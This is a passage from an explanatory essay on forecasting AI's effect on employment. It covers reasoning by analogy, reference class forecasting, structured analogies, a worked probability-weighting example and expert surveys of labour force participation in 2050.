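Saving labour did not create the farmhands' new jobs, since tractors could do the same work whether or not a factory was hiring nearby. People moved back to farms during the Depression, when factories were not hiring, which is good evidence that the jobs elsewhere mattered. The similarity in the top row, which optimists usually cite, therefore supports their view only as far as there is reason to expect similar jobs in the future.

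Paul Bartha, a philosopher who developed this approach in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010), says that anyone who argues by analogy must state how the shared features are connected to the outcome in the known case, and give a reason to think that the same connection could hold more generally. Saying "AI is like the tractor" does neither. A claim that others can check would be that displaced farmhands found work because other industries needed skills that tractors lacked, and that some industries will need skills that AI lacks.

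The same test applies to pessimists. Detroit and San Francisco both depend heavily on a few large companies, but much of Detroit's job loss came from employers moving to its suburbs and to other states. Anyone who predicts a similar decline in San Francisco needs a reason to expect employers to leave there too, or another cause that would have the same effect.

### Forecasting from a group of past cases

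Relying on one analogy is risky because the forecaster can choose whichever case suits her. Reference class forecasting tries to avoid this by using many cases. The forecaster picks a set of sufficiently similar past cases, called the reference class, and uses how often each outcome occurred in it as the starting odds. She adjusts for what is special about the new case only after setting those odds.

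The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who developed the idea with Amos Tversky, liked to illustrate it with a school textbook he was helping to write. His team expected to finish in about two years. He asked a colleague how long similar teams had taken, and learned that about 40 per cent had never finished and the rest had needed seven to ten years. His own team took eight years. The planner Bent Flyvbjerg later applied the method to construction. In a sample of 58 rail projects, he and his colleagues found that costs had exceeded estimates by an average of 45 per cent, a useful starting point for anyone planning a railway.

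When few cases are available, forecasters can at least use them systematically. In a method called *structured analogies*, experts list as many similar cases as they can think of, rate how similar each one is, and match its result to a possible outcome of the new case. Someone else then derives the forecast, so that the experts cannot skew it towards the outcome they prefer.

Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, asked experts to predict what the parties would decide in eight real conflicts. Experts who used unaided judgement were right 32 per cent of the time, little better than guessing, while those who used structured analogies were right 46 per cent of the time. Accuracy was 60 per cent among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Letting experts collaborate did not help.

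Analogies therefore seem to improve forecasts, though the forecasts were still wrong in more than half of these cases. The 60 per cent figure also overstates what the method can do, because people who know several similar conflicts from experience probably understand conflicts better anyway. It is a poor guide to forecasts about AI, because nobody has direct experience of an economy in which machines can do most human work, whereas disputes between employers and unions have happened thousands of times.

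### Which class does AI belong to?

A forecaster also has to decide which past cases count as similar, and different choices can give nearly opposite answers.

| Reference class | What usually happened |
|---|---|
| New technologies that people feared would cause mass unemployment | No lasting national unemployment |
| Sudden competition for a town's main industry | Lasting loss of earnings for many workers |
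| Machines that took over nearly all the tasks of one occupation | Employment in that occupation collapsed |
| Machines that could do nearly all human work | No cases |

AI arguably already belongs in the first three classes and may one day belong in the fourth. Forecasters cannot choose between the classes using statistics alone, because the choice depends on what they think caused the outcomes.

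Green and Armstrong ran into this problem when they applied structured analogies to climate change by looking for cases similar to what they called the "global warming alarm movement". In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013), the statistician Andrew Gelman found their general approach appealing but the execution "disturbingly flawed".

One problem with using past alarms to forecast global warming is that they are grouped by how people reacted, and the temperature does not depend on how alarmed anyone is. The class of "technologies that people feared would cause mass unemployment" has the same problem. People feared for the jobs of hand-loom weavers, Depression-era farmhands and today's translators, but these workers' prospects depended on which skills employers still wanted. Grouping technologies by the share of human skills they could replace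 would be closer to the cause of job losses, but no past technology was as general as AI might become.

Narrower questions have better reference classes. Many studies have followed displaced workers, so a forecaster can say with some confidence that a 55-year-old who loses a specialised job will probably earn less afterwards. Many records also show how long firms take to adopt new equipment. Goldman's forecast about the timing of layoffs uses a small but relevant class of this kind, the several recessions the United States has had since automation began.

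### A worked forecast

A forecaster who is unsure whether AI is an ordinary technology or something new can make a forecast for each case and average the two, weighted by how likely she thinks each case is.

Suppose mass unemployment means that at least a fifth of the people who want paid work cannot find it for five years or more, beginning before 2050. Suppose its chance is 2 per cent if AI behaves like past technology and 50 per cent if AI replaces most human skills. If there is a 10 per cent chance that AI replaces most human skills, the forecast is:

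0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 50% = 6.8%

If that chance is 50 per cent, the forecast becomes:

0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 50% = 26%

The table shows what happens when the forecaster also changes her mind about how dangerous such an AI would be for employment, while the 2 per cent stays the same.

| Chance that AI replaces most human skills | Forecast if mass unemployment would then have a 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
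|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.8% | 6.8% | 9.8% |
| 30% | 7.4% | 16.4% | 25.4% |
| 50% | 11% | 26% | 41% |

Past episodes mainly inform the 2 per cent chance that ordinary technology would cause mass unemployment. If a historian proved that it never could, the overall forecast would fall only from 6.8 to 5 per cent. But if new evidence doubled the chance that AI will replace most human skills, from 10 to 20 per cent, the forecast would rise to 11.6 per cent.

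History is almost no help in estimating that 10 per cent. Better evidence comes from measuring what AI systems can do, how quickly they are improving and how much they cost to run. The 50 per cent depends on things that economists can so far study mostly in models such as Restrepo's, including whether any essential work would still need people. History is some help here, because it shows how slowly firms tend to reorganise and how governments respond to unemployment, but those firms and governments were dealing with machines that still needed workers.

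Dividing the future into two cases is crude, because AI might replace most office skills but few manual ones. The forecaster could give this third case a 30 per cent chance and put the risk of mass unemployment in it at 10 per cent. If the replacement of most human skills keeps its 10 per cent chance, ordinary technology has the remaining 60 per cent. With the risk of mass unemployment at 2 per cent under ordinary technology and 50 per cent if most human skills are replaced, the overall risk is 0.6 × 2% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.1 × 50%, or 9.2 per cent.

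People who argue that the alarm has always been wrong are in effect putting the chance that AI is a new kind of technology at zero, while those who call history irrelevant are putting it at 100 per cent. Few people would defend either number if they had to write it down.

### What economists and AI researchers expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports conditional forecasts of this kind from 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in companies or policy, 38 superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took about eight hours to complete.

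The survey described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now. It outperforms all freelance programmers, paralegals and clerical workers, and robots can help in any home or factory. Participants estimated the probability of each scenario and then forecast the economy in each.

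The main measure of employment was the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6 per cent in January 2025. The table shows the average probability each group assigned to rapid progress and the group's median forecasts of participation in 2050.

| Group | Chance of rapid progress by 2030 | Participation in 2050, all things considered | Participation in 2050 after rapid progress |
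|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 16% | 59.7% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 13% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| General public | 18% | 60.0% | 58.0% |

Much of the fall is due to an ageing population, not AI. Economists expected participation of 59.2 per cent in 2050 even if AI progressed slowly. The difference between that and 55.0 per cent is about 11 million people in today's population, which Karger and colleagues round to 10 million.

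Economists expected unemployment of 6 per cent in 2050 after rapid AI progress, compared with 5 per cent in their overall forecast. The AI experts expected 8 per cent. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, notes that 6 per cent is below US rates after the 2008 financial crisis. Labour force participation was last below 60 per cent in the 1960s, when far fewer women had paid jobs.

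Those medians don't show the more worrying outcomes that the economists thought possible. Combining the economists' individual ranges, Karger and colleagues found about a 14 per cent chance that participation would be below 45 per cent in 2050 if AI progressed rapidly. That would mean losing more than a quarter of the labour force, though some people might leave because they no longer needed to work.

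Economists saw roughly a one-in-seven chance of an outcome comparable to mass unemployment if AI progresses rapidly, compared with one in two in the worked example. They gave rapid progress a 14 per cent chance, so this scenario adds about 2 percentage points to the overall forecast. The total should be higher, because the slower scenarios also carry some risk, and AI that progresses slowly until 2030 could still become very capable by 2040.

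### Where the forecasters disagree

Economists who disagree about AI's effect on employment might disagree about how good AI will become, or about what very good AI would do to the economy. The economist Tom Cunningham has argued that they disagree mostly about how good AI will become, but Karger and colleagues found that they disagree mostly about what very good AI would do.

A quarter of economists gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7 per cent or less, and a quarter gave it 20 per cent or more. If one economist put the chance at 6.7 per cent and another at 20 per cent, but both expected rapid progress to lower participation in 2050 by 4.2 percentage points compared with slow progress, their overall forecasts would differ by only about half a point. But economists also disagreed about the effect. If progress was rapid, a quarter expected participation of 50 per cent or less, and a quarter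 expected 60 per cent or more.

Part of that gap may still come from different expectations about AI. Two people can accept the rapid scenario but imagine different machines, one just good enough to fit it and the other far better. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but think it matters little, because participants who departed from the scenario usually did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics.

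The survey is not an independent check on arguments from history, because the economists used the same arguments. Their most common reason for expecting very capable AI to change the economy only modestly was that new technology spreads slowly, and they cited electricity, cars and personal computers. The survey's website also displayed historical data prominently, which Karger and colleagues say may have kept the forecasts too close to the past. Precedent is a reasonable guide to how slowly firms will adopt technology by 2030, but a weaker reason to expect modest effects in 2050 if AI surpassed people at most tasks twenty years earlier.

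Of the 4,866 experts contacted, 147 completed the survey, about 3 per cent. Adjusting the economists' results for experience and continent made little difference, but that adjustment cannot correct the results if people with certain views were more willing to spend eight hours on the subject.

AI researchers in a related project were more pessimistic than economists. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel that answers monthly surveys about AI. In February 2026 its members answered a shorter version of the same questions. Karger and colleagues report that the median computer scientist on the panel expected labour force participation to be 50 per cent in 2050 if AI progressed rapidly, and a quarter expected 30 per cent or less. At 30 per cent, the share of adults who have or want a job would be less than half what it is today.

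Even these researchers were more cautious about the near future than some company leaders. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), summarising the panel's earlier surveys, reports that the median expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2 per cent by 2030, while some industry leaders predicted unemployment of at least 10 to 20 per cent. Views also differ within Anthropic. Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Peter McCrory, the company's head of economics, saw no significant effect on the American labour market in July 2026. The forecast by Amodei, its chief executive, could still be right, because it concerns later years and more capable systems.

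Economists often decline to predict when they do not have to give a number. In May 2026 the Clark Center at the University of Chicago asked a panel of American economists whether AI would substantially raise unemployment in rich countries within ten years. Chicago Booth Review reports that almost two-thirds were uncertain, a quarter disagreed and fewer than 10 per cent agreed. But more than half thought that AI would reduce the earnings potential of substantial numbers of highly skilled workers.

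Despite the uncertainty, more than 200 economists and 16 Nobel laureates signed an open letter about AI in July 2026, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *'We are driving in the fog'*. The signatories warned that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and that institutions must act now, as ABC7 San Francisco's *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) reports. A 7 per cent chance of mass unemployment would justify a good deal of preparation, even though it would probably never happen.

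### Are the experts updating fast enough?

Experts may be underestimating how quickly AI will improve. In the panel's 2025 surveys, the median expert gave AI a 20 per cent chance of substantially helping to solve a highly complex mathematical problem by 2030, according to Wladawsky-Berger. AI had done this by late 2026. One early success is weak evidence of a general bias, since events with a 20 per cent chance do happen, but it is a reason to give rapid progress a higher probability than the experts did in 2025.

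In February 2026, the median economist on the panel gave rapid AI progress a 20 per cent chance, compared with 10 per cent in the survey by Karger and colleagues, although the two groups contained different people. Yet the panel's median forecast of labour force participation in 2050 was slightly higher, at 60 per cent compared with 58.3 per cent in the other survey.
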